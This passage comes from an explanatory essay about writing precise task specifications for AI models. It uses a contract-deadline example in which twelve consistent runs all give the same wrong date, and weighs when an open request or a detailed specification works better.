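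If both groups had quoted the same period and still disagreed, the cause might be an unclear decision rule or a contract with two defensible readings. In the second case, the lawyer should stop rewording the request and decide which reading to rely on.

In the second round, all 12 runs answer "no" and wrongly give October 19 as the earliest date for ending the contract. Under clause 18, a notice takes effect only when a courier delivers it, which happened on September 7. The 45 days end on October 22, so the client has to wait until October 23. A letter sent on October 19 would be four days early and could put the client in breach.

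The test couldn't reveal this error because every prompt lacked the courier's receipt, which was still in the client's files. A careful answer would have listed the delivery date as missing, but a model that overlooks the missing date once may do so 12 times. Consistency didn't indicate accuracy in the older legal tests either.

Other checks are better at finding shared errors. Riasat caught the invented gene names by looking up each one in the table, and a lawyer can search the documents for each quotation. The lawyer can also recalculate the deadline by hand, reading every clause that affects it, or try the specification on an old dispute whose outcome is known. Twelve runs are excessive for a routine email but reasonable when an error could lead a client to end a contract wrongly.

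### Whether a complete specification defeats the purpose

Kowal raises the serious objection that writing a precise specification requires already knowing the field well enough to foresee every interpretation, and that someone who knows that much probably didn't need the model for the analysis.

But stating a task and doing it are different kinds of work. An overtime rule takes one sentence to state but much longer to apply to 400 employees. Participants in the online forum worked out what Erdős meant in Problem 728 without solving it. A specification can also be reused, because the lawyer's next contract dispute will need the same seven parts with different contents.

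The objection is stronger when the user doesn't know that a choice exists. Someone who doesn't realize that trading volume can be measured in either shares or dollars won't know to specify dollars. Kowal's remedy of asking the model for questions first can reveal such choices, but the user still has to judge the answers. If nobody involved knows enough to do that, a longer prompt won't help, and the task needs a person with the expertise.

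An open request is better for finding possibilities. Kowal recommends letting the model interpret the question freely when the user is exploring, and being precise when a decision depends on the answer. The furniture retailer's lawyer might first ask what ways out of the contract could exist and which documents would matter. The reply might mention the courier's receipt. It might also mention clause 11, renegotiation or a claim for damages, which the finished specification treats as side issues or leaves out.

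Another reason to start with an open request, according to Anthropic's article, is that a model will follow very specific instructions even when a different approach would be better. The article suggests asking for a "blind spot pass," in which the model explains what a newcomer to the subject is likely to overlook. For matters of taste, such as the design of a web page, it recommends asking for several different drafts and reacting to them, because people often recognize what they want only when they see it. These suggestions come from one employee's experience, not from an experiment. Trying an open request first carries little risk as long as the user writes the specification before relying on an answer.
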